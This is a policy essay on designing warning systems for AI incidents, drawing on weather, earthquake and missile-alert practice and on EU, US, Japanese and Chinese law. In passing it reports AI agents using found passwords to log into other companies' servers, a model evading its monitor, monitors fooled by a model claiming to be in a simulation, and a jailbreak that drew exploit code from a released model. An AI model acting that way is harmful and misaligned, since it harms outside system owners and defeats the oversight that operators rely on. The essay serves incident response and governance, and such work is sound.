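An AI warning system could separate official from experimental warnings, as weather agencies do. The official layer would hold verified warnings, and the experimental layer would hold automated monitors, forecasts of future incidents and leads from public sources. This design is a proposal and doesn't describe the rules of CAISSI, the EU AI Office or any other AI body.

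| Product | Layer | Suitable uses | Unsuitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from an anomaly monitor | Experimental | Saving logs, assigning an analyst, asking a server's owner for records | Ordering a shutdown |
| Forecast, such as the chance of another break-in this month | Experimental | Planning staff, choosing which tests to inspect first | Restricting a particular developer |
| Open-source lead, such as a transcript posted online | Experimental | Asking the developer for the original records | Accusing the developer in public |
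| Verified warning | Official | Repairs, pauses, public notices, decisions by officials | Anything outside the systems and dates it covers |

Information could enter the official layer in two ways. First, an analyst could verify a single lead, for instance by matching a posted transcript to the developer's logs, and the office could then issue a warning about that event. The source of the lead would stay experimental. Second, the office could promote a monitor or forecasting method, so that its future results would be official without a new investigation each time. Promoting a method needs much stronger evidence than verifying a lead, because it covers alerts that nobody has seen yet.

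A reasonable set of tests for promotion would be:

- Before the trial, the office writes down what will count as a correct alert, a false alarm and a missed incident.
- The monitor runs on new records, and the office keeps every result, including the days without an alert.
- The monitor does better than a simple alternative, such as flagging every login to an outside server.
- Trial recipients understand the alerts and can say what they would do about them.
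- The office has the staff to check and correct alerts at night and at weekends.
- Somebody who did not build the monitor approves it, and users get notice of the change.

The second test rules out the common shortcut of testing a monitor on the same cases used to adjust it. If a team adjusts a monitor until it detects the break-ins of April 2026, its success on those break-ins shows only that it fits old cases. A second analyst or an independent log can catch errors in individual alerts, as the earlier calculation of false alarms showed, but neither can make up for testing the monitor on the wrong data.

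An AI office should also decide separately whether to make each of a monitor's outputs official. Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 to predict one measure of sunlight, found those predictions substantially worse than they expected, and left them out of the live forecasts. The office could similarly make a monitor's login alerts official while keeping its guesses about an agent's motives experimental.

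An office should return a product to the experimental layer when the evidence behind its promotion no longer holds. A monitor's false alarms might rise well above the rate in the trial, or it might miss a serious incident for a reason likely to recur. Some of Anthropic's monitors would have had to go back for the second reason, because they accepted a model's claim that it was in a simulation. A change in the data can also be a reason. When the European weather centre upgraded its forecasting system in May 2026, the WeatherNext team included data from the new version in its training. An AI monitor's data changes in this way whenever a developer releases a new model, and a monitor tested on one model's written reasoning may not work on the next model's.

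Retiring a warning product makes sense if a better one does the same job or nobody can pay for the staff. The National Weather Service publishes a proposal and invites comments before it ends an official product, and gives at least 30 days' notice before it ends an experimental one. Users who have built the alerts into their procedures need that time. But if a monitor starts sending false shutdown advice, the office should suspend it at once and consult afterwards.

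### A specimen warning, its update and its cancellation

These messages continue the invented case of the testing firm whose agent used an old password. The supplier's name, "Larkfield", is invented too. The coded fields come first.

| Field | Warning | Update | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AI-2026-31 | AI-2026-31-U1 | AI-2026-31-C1 |
| Sent | Wednesday 9 December, 10:00 | Friday 11 December, 15:00 | Monday 14 December, 11:00 |
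| Status | Actual | Actual | Actual |
| Message type | Alert | Update | Cancel |
| References | None | AI-2026-31 | AI-2026-31 and AI-2026-31-U1 |
| Sharing | TLP:AMBER | TLP:AMBER | TLP:CLEAR |
| Urgency | Immediate | Immediate | Past |
| Severity | Moderate | Moderate | Minor |
| Certainty | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Expiry | Friday 11 December, 17:00 | Tuesday 15 December, 17:00 | None |

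The warning:

> OFFICIAL WARNING, PRELIMINARY. Today, replace stored passwords in AI test environments built from versions 4 and 5 of the Larkfield template. An AI agent under test found an old password in a configuration file and used it to log in to another company's server. The agent's transcript and the network log both show this. A second firm has reported a similar login. Both firms use the Larkfield template, but we have not confirmed that the password came from it. We estimate a 5% to 30% chance that your copy contains it. Keep your logs and search them for logins to machines outside the test. Consider pausing any agent that can reach other companies' systems. Larkfield is checking both versions, and we will write again by 17:00 on Friday.

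The update:

> OFFICIAL UPDATE. This replaces the warning of 9 December. Larkfield found no stored password in version 5 of its template, so if you use only that version, you can stop checking. Version 4 is still under investigation. It may contain an old password of the kind that an AI agent used to enter another company's server, and we still estimate the chance at 5% to 30%. If you use version 4, replace its stored passwords now, keep your logs and search them for outside logins. Consider pausing any agent that can reach other companies' systems. We will write again by 17:00 on Tuesday.

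The cancellation:

> OFFICIAL CANCELLATION of the warning of 9 December and the update of 11 December. The Larkfield template did not contain the password. Larkfield and our own analysts have checked version 4 and found no stored password. The two testing firms had each added the same weak password themselves. We wrongly connected their reports because both firms use the template. The two logins did happen, and we are still working with the owners of the servers. You can stop checking the template, but keep your new passwords. Please send this message to everyone who received the warning from you.

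The update repeats the advice because it replaces the warning, and someone who missed the warning must be able to act on the update alone. The cancellation separates the false claim about the template from the true one about the logins, because a server's owner might otherwise conclude that the break-in never happened. It can also be shared more freely than the warning, since copies of the warning may have spread further than AMBER allows and Larkfield's customers may have heard that its product was unsafe. All three messages depend on the sender having the right to issue and cancel them.

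### When labels get lost or become an excuse

A recipient may paste the second paragraph of a warning into a chat message and leave out "preliminary". Google's disclaimer for WeatherNext 3 is at the end of its launch post, and many people who check the rain in Search will never see it. The sender can make readers less likely to miss a warning's status by repeating it in the headline and in the sentence that makes the uncertain claim. A sentence such as "We have not confirmed that the password came from it" still shows that the claim is uncertain when someone pastes the paragraph without the coloured banner at the top of the page.

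The Common Alerting Protocol supports digital signatures, so a receiving system can detect that somebody has altered a signed message. A signature doesn't protect text that a person retypes or photographs, so the sender can also include the warning's identifier and the address of a page showing its current status, and set a short expiry. Readers of an old copy could then at least see that it was out of date.

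The label "experimental" can also give people an excuse to do nothing. Suppose a monitor on trial flags a login at 2 a.m., and the duty engineer ignores it because the rules forbid relying on experimental alerts. Her decision would be consistent with the wording on weather prototypes, which rules out using them for operational decisions. That wording is too broad for AI incidents, where saving a log takes almost no effort and the log may be gone by morning. The label should therefore name the easy steps that recipients are expected to take. The alerting protocol already has suitable values for recommended action, including "monitor" and "assess", although "assess" is not for public warnings.

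It would also help if the office required an analyst to confirm, reject or extend every serious experimental alert within, say, four hours and to record the reason. If the analyst confirmed the danger but no approved type of warning fitted it, the office could use an emergency exception like the National Weather Service's. A monitor with many false alarms would keep analysts busy all night, so the deadline should apply only to alerts above a threshold that the office has set in advance.

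The experimental label can also protect the issuer. A developer or agency might keep a useful product experimental for years to avoid answering for its mistakes. The weather service makes this harder by limiting most trials to one year and evaluation to 90 days, though it can grant extensions. An AI office could adopt the same limits and publish its reasons for each extension.

### Too few incidents to test a forecast

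Earthquake forecasters have many more test cases. An international project, described in the *Preface to the Focus Section on the Collaboratory* (2018), uses fixed statistical tests to compare forecasts with earthquakes that happen after forecasters submit their models. In 2018 it was evaluating more than 400 models and versions. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports that 27 of the project's models ran automatically from August 2007 to August 2018. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of 1-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (2023) counts nearly 600 earthquakes that researchers could use to score such forecasts.

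The table of AI incidents from 2026 has eight rows. Suppose a monitor had caught all eight. If its true detection rate were only 69%, it would still have caught all eight by luck about 5% of the time:

0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05

If a monitor catches all eight incidents in a test, it could still be missing nearly a third of incidents in general, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To rule out any detection rate below 95% by the same standard, the monitor would have to catch 59 incidents in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Both figures assume that the incidents are independent, which may not hold here because several of the 2026 incidents came from the same developer's test set-ups.

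An office has several imperfect ways to enlarge the sample. It can count near misses, if developers report them. It can ask testers to plant simulated break-ins among ordinary records, although a monitor may detect staged incidents more easily than real ones. Several developers could run the same monitor and pool the results, if they agree on what counts as an incident. The office can also extend the trial, as the weather service does when too few representative cases occur.

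None of this has to delay a warning about an event that has already happened, because the office can verify an agent's login from the server's records without knowing how often the monitor is right. Forecasts of future incidents depend on a track record, so they will probably have to stay experimental for years. An office could still publish them if it printed each probability with the number of cases behind it.

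## Who may issue, change and withdraw a warning

Issuing authority is the legal or delegated right to publish, change or cancel an official warning. The sender of the invented Larkfield warning needed this authority, but very few bodies clearly have it for AI. Governments decide in advance, in different ways, who holds it for storms, floods and missiles.

| Model | Example | Who may issue | Who withdraws | Main weakness |
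|---|---|---|---|---|
| One authorised voice | Japanese weather warnings | One agency, with narrow exceptions | The same agency | If the agency misses the danger, nobody else may warn |
| Many issuers on one system | US public alerts | Approved federal, state, local and tribal authorities | Whoever issued the alert | One unprepared office can alarm a whole state |
| Open publication | Security research and most AI warnings | Anyone | Whoever published it, if they choose | Readers must judge every source for themselves |

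### Japan's single voice

Japan's *Meteorological Service Act* (1952, in English from Japanese Law Translation) defines a warning as a forecast made to warn that a serious disaster may occur. Only the Japan Meteorological Agency may issue a warning about weather, earthquakes, tsunamis or floods. Anyone else who does so risks a fine of up to 500,000 yen, and a court can also fine the person's employer. A Cabinet Order allows a narrow exception for mayors who cannot get the agency's tsunami warnings in time.

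Licensed private companies may sell forecasts. They must be equipped to receive the agency's warnings quickly and must try to pass them on to their customers. In a history of Japan's private weather companies, Ritsuo Murakami explains that the state kept the sole right to issue warnings because conflicting messages could cause confusion.

On 8 October 2009, as a typhoon approached central Japan, a licensed company announced a different landfall point from the Japan Meteorological Agency's. Three weeks later, the agency argued in a public statement that people and local authorities need clear, consistent information when disaster is close, and that this requires a single source. It pointed out that its licences already limited companies to explaining the agency's own information on typhoon tracks. Under this rule, the public may not see a company's forecast even if it is better than the agency's.

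The agency is the only body allowed to issue warnings, and it is also required to issue them. The bill it proposed in 2007 to extend the ban to earthquake shaking and volcanoes also required it to warn about both. The agency also has its own observation network. No AI office has a comparable duty or sees most of the evidence, so giving one a monopoly would stop the people who usually notice incidents first from issuing warnings.

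Japan's rule on withdrawal would be easier to copy. When a warning is no longer needed, the agency must immediately notify the police, prefectures, telephone companies and public broadcaster that received it, and the broadcaster must announce the withdrawal. Warnings of earthquake shaking are exempt.

### Many issuers in the United States

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the system that carries US public alerts to phones, radio and television. Federal, state, local and tribal authorities can send alerts through it. Each one signs an agreement with FEMA, trains its staff and receives permission to send certain types of alert to a certain area. FEMA doesn't check the facts behind an alert, such as whether a dam is failing when a county sends a flood alert about it.

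This arrangement lets the body closest to the evidence decide, since a county emergency office may know about a failing dam well before federal agencies do. An AI version could let CISA issue warnings about break-ins, CAISI about the behaviour of models, and a state office about incidents that developers report to it. Nobody has built such a system. Because AI incidents often fall within several bodies' remits, it would also need a rule about who is responsible for each warning. US counties rarely need one because their borders are clear. The simplest rule would make the first issuer responsible for every update and cancellation until another body agreed in writing to take over.

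### Warnings that anyone can publish

Hugging Face did not need permission to disclose the July attack, but under a Japanese-style ban it would have had to persuade an agency first. Open publication also lets people warn about things a government would prefer to keep quiet.

When anyone can issue a warning, nobody has to correct a mistake, so a false warning can keep circulating after its author has lost interest. A small company may also be unable to tell a careful evaluator from somebody seeking attention. A government can deal with much of these problems by reserving the label "official" for approved issuers while leaving everyone else free to warn.

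There is still a strong case for at least one public issuer. Bodganova, Suwa and Siercke, writing about weather services, argue that early warnings are ultimately a government's responsibility and should reach everyone without an extra fee. A haulage company that doesn't subscribe to a commercial threat service needs to know about a compromised password as much as a bank does.

### The EU's qualified alert, step by step

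Of the jurisdictions covered here, only the EU has a legal procedure specifically for expert warnings about AI models. Article 90 of the AI Act lets a scientific panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how. Both are in force. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission's page about the panel gives its size as 60 members, the most the regulation allows.

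The panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The procedure is as follows:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time on their own initiative. An outside evaluator or a worried employee cannot file one and would have to persuade a member to take up the matter.
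2. They collect evidence. If three members ask, the chair may request a hearing, but the Commission must publish its participants and conclusions. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can ask for documents from the developer if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide on the request.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 of 60.
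4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface. It must give a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

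The two-week deadline can move much later, because it runs from the day the alert is complete and the Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. If the panel sends an alert on 1 February 2027, the decision is due by 15 February. If the Office then asks a question on 12 February and the panel answers on the 26th, the deadline moves to 12 March. This timetable makes sense for a difficult judgement about a model's abilities, but it is far too slow for an agent that is breaking into systems now.

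Members can start an alert themselves, but only an appointed rapporteur can ask for a developer's documents, and the panel does not make that appointment. Under the regulation, rapporteurs and contributors are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert that the Office did not request would therefore work unpaid, and perhaps without access to the best evidence.

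The majority requirement protects developers from one expert's mistake or grudge. The European Commission justifies it by pointing to the consequences an alert could have for the developer. But the requirement could also block a correct warning. If 30 members vote for an alert and 30 do not, the alert fails, and the confidentiality rules bar the 30 supporters from publishing any confidential evidence they saw.

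The regulation gives less detail on changing an alert than on issuing one. The interface must allow the panel to correct, modify or withdraw an alert, but the regulation sets no separate voting rule for these actions. The panel can set one in its own rules of procedure. A sensible rule would let the chair correct a wrong date or contact at once but require a vote to withdraw the panel's conclusion.

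The panel does not appear to have made any qualified alerts public in its first six months, though it may have sent some. The regulation requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, subject to confidentiality, but does not clearly require the same for alerts. It also does not require the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert.

The Larkfield warning would not fit this procedure. It concerned a configuration template, not a dangerous general-purpose model, and the firms at risk needed to know that day. A qualified alert goes only to the AI Office, so someone else would still have to warn the firms.

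### What the British and American bodies may do

None of the four bodies in this table has a legal procedure like the EU's for warnings about AI models.

| Body | May publish | May require |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test results and research | Nothing, because it is not a regulator |
| CAISSI | Evaluations, guidance and voluntary standards | Nothing |
| CISA | Alerts and advisories about cyber threats | Action by federal civilian agencies, through binding directives |
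| SI Force | Statements and policy recommendations | Nothing, on the evidence of its known remit |

CISA comes closest to being an official issuer, because it already sends cyber warnings under its own authority by an established procedure. If a flaw is serious enough, CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix it by a set date, but its advisories aren't binding on private companies, including AI developers. It could advise companies to replace the passwords in a template, but it would be less familiar with a case in which a model deceives its monitors without breaking into anything.

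CAISSI and the UK institute know more about such models. Their authority is mainly scientific, so a company can reject their findings without breaking a rule, though it may struggle to explain this to customers. Both also rely on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, so an institute that publishes an alarming result against a developer's wishes might get less access next time.

The SI Force has more political weight than either but a less certain role in issuing warnings. Stan reports that the force agreed at its October meeting to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risk. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". It may shape policy, but it can't be used to warn a testing firm about a danger today. The force's planned reporting system would bring early warnings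 to the government, but that alone wouldn't give anyone the authority to pass them on.

If the force declared a named model dangerous, many companies would probably act at once. The statement would come from powerful officials, but an official warning, in the sense weather agencies use, also requires a tested procedure. The force would first need to decide who checks the evidence and who can retract the statement.

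### Developers and independent evaluators

A developer's warning may have more immediate effect than a government's, although it has no official status. The developer can write to every customer, shut off a feature and explain what it found in its logs. Its terms of service may also let it suspend a customer who ignores the warning. It cannot suspend a rival's customers or anyone running their own copy of a model whose weights are public.

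Independent evaluators have even less formal power. When METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack in August, recipients were free to ignore it. The account's influence came from METR's reputation and access to evidence. Evaluators usually get access through a contract, which can also give the developer a say over publication. A testing firm should therefore settle in advance whether it may warn a victim without the developer's consent. Otherwise, an engineer who finds an unauthorised login may have to wait days for two companies' lawyers before warning the victim.

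An official issuer that adopts an outsider's warning should say which claims it has verified, because readers will otherwise assume it has verified all of them. For example, if the issuer has confirmed that an agent logged in but not the outside evaluator's explanation of why, it can report the login as confirmed and attribute the explanation to the evaluator.

### China's graded warnings

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, has four warning levels for natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies. Red is the most serious, followed by orange, yellow and blue. The level depends on how urgent the danger is, how it is developing and how much harm it could do. Local governments at county level and above issue these warnings within their own authority. The government that issues a warning must adjust the level as the situation changes and lift the warning when the danger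 has passed.

This gives each warning an owner and lets the owner lower it without admitting it was false. With only "warning" and "no warning", an official who learns that the danger is smaller must either keep the full warning or cancel it. The disadvantage is that a colour combines several judgements, so an orange warning could mean a likely but moderate danger or an unlikely but severe one.

China has extended parts of this system to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels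 of severity, and follow the Emergency Response Law's four phases: prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery.

Unlike a severity level, which grades an incident, a warning level grades a danger that may still be coming. China's separate emergency plan for cybersecurity does have red, orange, yellow and blue warnings. The national cyberspace authority issues red warnings, and provinces and ministries can issue lower levels within their own areas. An AI-driven cyberattack could presumably lead to a warning under that plan. It is much less clear who would issue one about a model that had learned to evade its developer's control but had not attacked anyone.

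The colours could cause confusion. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI that sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for a model's abilities. Approaching a yellow line calls for more safeguards, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. A company that announced "our model has reached a yellow line" would be describing its own test results, but people might mistake this for a government's yellow warning.

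Zhang and colleagues conclude that China already requires pre-release assessments and incident reports, but that its measures to prepare for AI emergencies remain underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety policies that set out what happens at each threshold. These proposals would mostly improve detection and preparation, and would not settle who issues a public warning.

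### L'Aquila: reassurance without an owner

For months before April 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, claimed he could predict larger ones from radon gas, and the authorities reported him for causing alarm. On 31 March a national commission of experts met in the city for about an hour. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the scientific community saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large earthquake unlikely.

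The earthquake on 6 April killed 309 people. Relatives said some victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance, when they would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015.

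The prosecution was about how the experts had assessed and communicated the risk, though some commentators described it as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. The public was listening to the official rather than to the scientists, who had the expertise, and nobody had a clear duty to check that his message matched what the scientists believed. Having one authorised voice would not have helped, since the authorities had already tried to silence the unofficial one, and the official message was wrong.

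Warning systems usually have strict rules for raising an alarm but few for saying that everything is fine. People act on reassurance too, so it needs a named author, evidence and an expiry date. For example, an office might truthfully announce during an AI incident that it has found no evidence of further break-ins. An official who shortened this to "there are no further break-ins" would be claiming something the office had not checked. Similarly, if the EU's AI Office closed a qualified alert, the developer could advertise this as proof that its model was safe.

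The prosecutions also showed that advisers can face personal consequences. Experts who fear prison for missing a danger may warn about everything or refuse to advise. The regulation on the EU's scientific panel has rules on members' independence and confidentiality but none on their legal liability. Dividing the roles more clearly would give experts some protection. They would sign a statement of what they know and how sure they are, and the official who turns it into public advice would sign for that advice.

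### Hawaii: 38 minutes to correct a mistake

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert to phones across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that "this is not a drill." A supervisor had started an unannounced exercise during a change of shift, and the officer at the terminal thought the threat was real. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm, which did not require a second person's approval.

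| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The agency sends the false alert |
| 8:10 | The state confirms with the US military that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but tells nobody who has already received it |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:45 | Phones receive the correction |

Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert, although the state knew after three minutes that the alert was false. The state agency had prepared a missile alert but had no template or rehearsed procedure for withdrawing one, so staff had to work out what kind of message to send and then write it. They also called FEMA about the correction, although Hawaii already had the legal authority to send it.

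Three days later Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, also sent a false missile alert and corrected it within about five minutes. The two cases are not closely matched, because NHK is a news organisation and its alert reached people through its app and website. But the contrast suggests that staff can correct a false alert quickly when they know how to send a correction.

Hawaii later required two people to send an alert and prepared a template for corrections. For AI incidents, it would usually make sense to require fewer people to withdraw a false warning than to issue a warning. If a hospital is wrongly told to shut down its scheduling system, that instruction needs to be withdrawn urgently. But cancelling a warning can also be a mistake, especially if the issuer trusts a developer's claim that it has regained control of an agent. One duty officer could therefore suspend a warning immediately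 by telling recipients that it is in doubt and that they should take no irreversible steps. A second person would have to confirm before the warning was cancelled.

A correction has to go out through the same channels as the original warning. If an AI office emailed a warning to 400 firms but posted the withdrawal only on its website, most of the firms would still be acting on the false warning. The office should test its cancellation messages in exercises as often as its warnings, and keep a deputy on call who may send cancellations when the usual issuer cannot.

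### Issuers with something to gain

A developer that warns about its own model may play down its own mistakes to avoid lawsuits, or play up the model's abilities because customers and investors like powerful products. Anthropic's July account of the break-ins excused its models too readily. The company blamed haste, but an outsider reading the account could not have told whether the cause was haste or self-interest. Somebody else should therefore check the developer's explanation before it goes into an official warning.

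Warnings about a rival's model need a different safeguard. Suppose a developer announces that a competitor's agent leaks passwords, the day before launching its own agent. The timing is suspicious, but the claim may be true. Banning such warnings would lose useful evidence, since competitors have the skill and motive to find each other's flaws. Instead of announcing the flaw itself, the developer could give its evidence to a neutral coordinator and disclose its conflict of interest. The competitor would get a few hours to correct factual errors but could not block the warning.

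An agency can have a conflict of interest without taking money from anyone. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. CAISSI is not a regulator, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. In 2025, under its old name, it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The commerce secretary used the evaluation to argue against relying on foreign AI.

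His use of the result doesn't make it wrong, and other laboratories can repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. The conflict matters more when the evidence is secret or the model is American. Readers would have more reason to trust the centre's warnings if it ran the same tests on domestic and foreign models and published both sets of results on a schedule that no minister or company could change.

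The EU separates the experts from the industry more formally. Members of the scientific panel may not work for or contract with an AI provider if this could affect their independence. They must publicly declare other interests, including those of close family. However, the AI Office helps run the secretariat that manages conflicts of interest, and it also receives the panel's alerts. The Office's role is to support European AI as well as supervise it. The regulation does not automatically exclude members who own shares in a developer. Such a member could declare the shares and still vote on an alert about a rival, unless the secretariat or the panel's rules prevented it.

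## Who may act on a warning, and what they can do

A warning gives its recipient information but no new powers. CISA can advise a developer to stop an agent, for example, but usually only the developer can stop it. Governments have a few ways to compel a developer to act. In June 2026, the US government did so using export rules not written for AI incidents, and Anthropic disabled two models for all users.

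### Why designs keep diagnosis and decision apart

An engineer can estimate how likely an agent is to break into another server. Deciding whether a hospital should go without its scheduling model for a day to prevent the break-in also depends on how the outage would affect patients, who would pay for it and who has the legal right to impose it. Designs for handling AI incidents therefore tend to have technical experts diagnose the problem and an accountable official or manager decide what to do. The EU's qualified alert already works this way, with the scientific panel describing the risk and the AI Office choosing the response.

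The split also protects the diagnosis, because an analyst whose rating would automatically take a profitable model off the market will feel pressure to lower it. If the analyst signs only the finding and the official signs only the decision, reviewers can also determine later which of them was wrong.

But the split adds a handover, and an official who can't follow the evidence may simply copy the experts' advice. Experts can also make the decision without appearing to. Gomez and colleagues' flowchart ends in an instruction to "escalate", "alert" or "discard", so whoever rates an incident's severity largely determines what governments do. Officials would have more freedom to decide if the experts instead described the likely consequences of each available action, including doing nothing.

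### The first 72 hours of an incident

One early-stage proposal, which its author published to invite criticism, applies this split to the first three days of a frontier AI incident. Suppose a model appears to have written working attack code and evaded its monitor. The stages can overlap:

1. **Hours 0–6, preserve the evidence.** The developer secures the logs, records which versions of the model and the tests it was using, and saves every prompt and output. If possible, it pauses access to the model by the route involved. Staff record what they saw separately from what they think it means.
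2. **Hours 6–24, verify.** The developer's investigators ask whether the code is new and works, whether the model really evaded monitoring and whether an outside user received anything usable. The model may only have repeated its training data, or the log may be faulty. They write a preliminary report that ranks the explanations and keeps their disagreements, but the developer may not certify its own account as final. An independent evaluator gets secure access and can refer the case to an authority with the power to require safeguards.
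3. **Hours 24–48, decide.** More experts assess how easily the behaviour recurs and how far it could spread. Officials then choose whether to halt access, warn similar laboratories, give technical details to the maintainers of the affected software or contact foreign governments. The assessment names who made the decision, on what basis and when.
4. **Hours 48–72, inform the public.** People learn whether access is paused, who is investigating and when to expect the next update. Details that would help someone repeat the attack go only to those who need them.

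Preserving evidence first makes sense, but this sequence delays the decision on whether to tell the affected maintainers until the second day. That is slow for victims, given that the attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days. A developer could tell the owner of a compromised server within hours, without waiting for an agreed explanation.

The 72 hours also start only when somebody notices the incident. For the break-ins of April 2026, that would have been late July.

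### The available actions and who controls them

| Action | Who can take it | Who can compel it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict or withdraw a released model | The developer, or a cloud provider for its own customers | The European Commission; the US Commerce Department, on disputed legal grounds | Copies of models with public weights stay in use |
| Pause training or internal tests | The developer | No clear power in the EU or US | Outsiders may not know that the work exists |
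| Warn other developers | The developer, an evaluator or a public body | No clear power in the EU or US | Trade secrets and competition law |
| Protect exposed systems | Their owners | CISA, for federal civilian agencies | The owners must first hear of the danger |
| Inform the public | Anyone who has the facts and is free to publish them | The SEC, for some incidents at public companies | Details can help attackers |

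Governments have the most power over products already on sale and the least over training and internal testing, where most of the incidents of 2026 began.

### What the European Commission can order

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and can evaluate the model if the developer's answers are insufficient. It can also demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems, so a warning about a hospital's scheduling tool might need to go to one of them.

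The strongest power is to remove a model from the market. After the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

The known steps so far are much milder. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 29th according to Mondaq, or the 24th according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

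A recall would protect European customers from a dangerous product, but it wouldn't stop a developer in California from training the same model or testing it on a poorly isolated network.

### American powers written for other purposes

The United States has no comparable law for AI models. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from 2024, concluded that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation, but listed older powers that might do part of the job:

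- The Defense Production Act gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Biden used it to require AI testing, under the order that Trump later revoked.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for many economic sanctions.
- Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad.
- The government can attach conditions to federal funding.
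- The FTC can use its consumer-protection powers.

According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the Defense Production Act is unlikely to be a stable legal basis for a government review of AI models, and courts would probably reject a review based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

In an emergency, the Commerce Department can impose export controls quickly by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control office, testified that the letters don't require the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does (S&P Global, 2026). The department can therefore act alone within hours, but fewer people check its reasoning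 first.

### June 2026: what officials had been told

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. The model is a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards to block dangerous requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable 5 release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

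Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. In response to their prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. According to Axios, Amazon also shared its report with officials, and at least five other companies called them by Friday morning.

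The finding reached the developer and the top of the government within days, without going through a coordinator. Kessler later denied that the decision was based on a phone call. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISSI, then called CAISI, was the part of the department that made such assessments.

Accounts of Friday's talks conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

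The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### What officials disclosed and what Anthropic disputed

The letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule about foreign military-intelligence users, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

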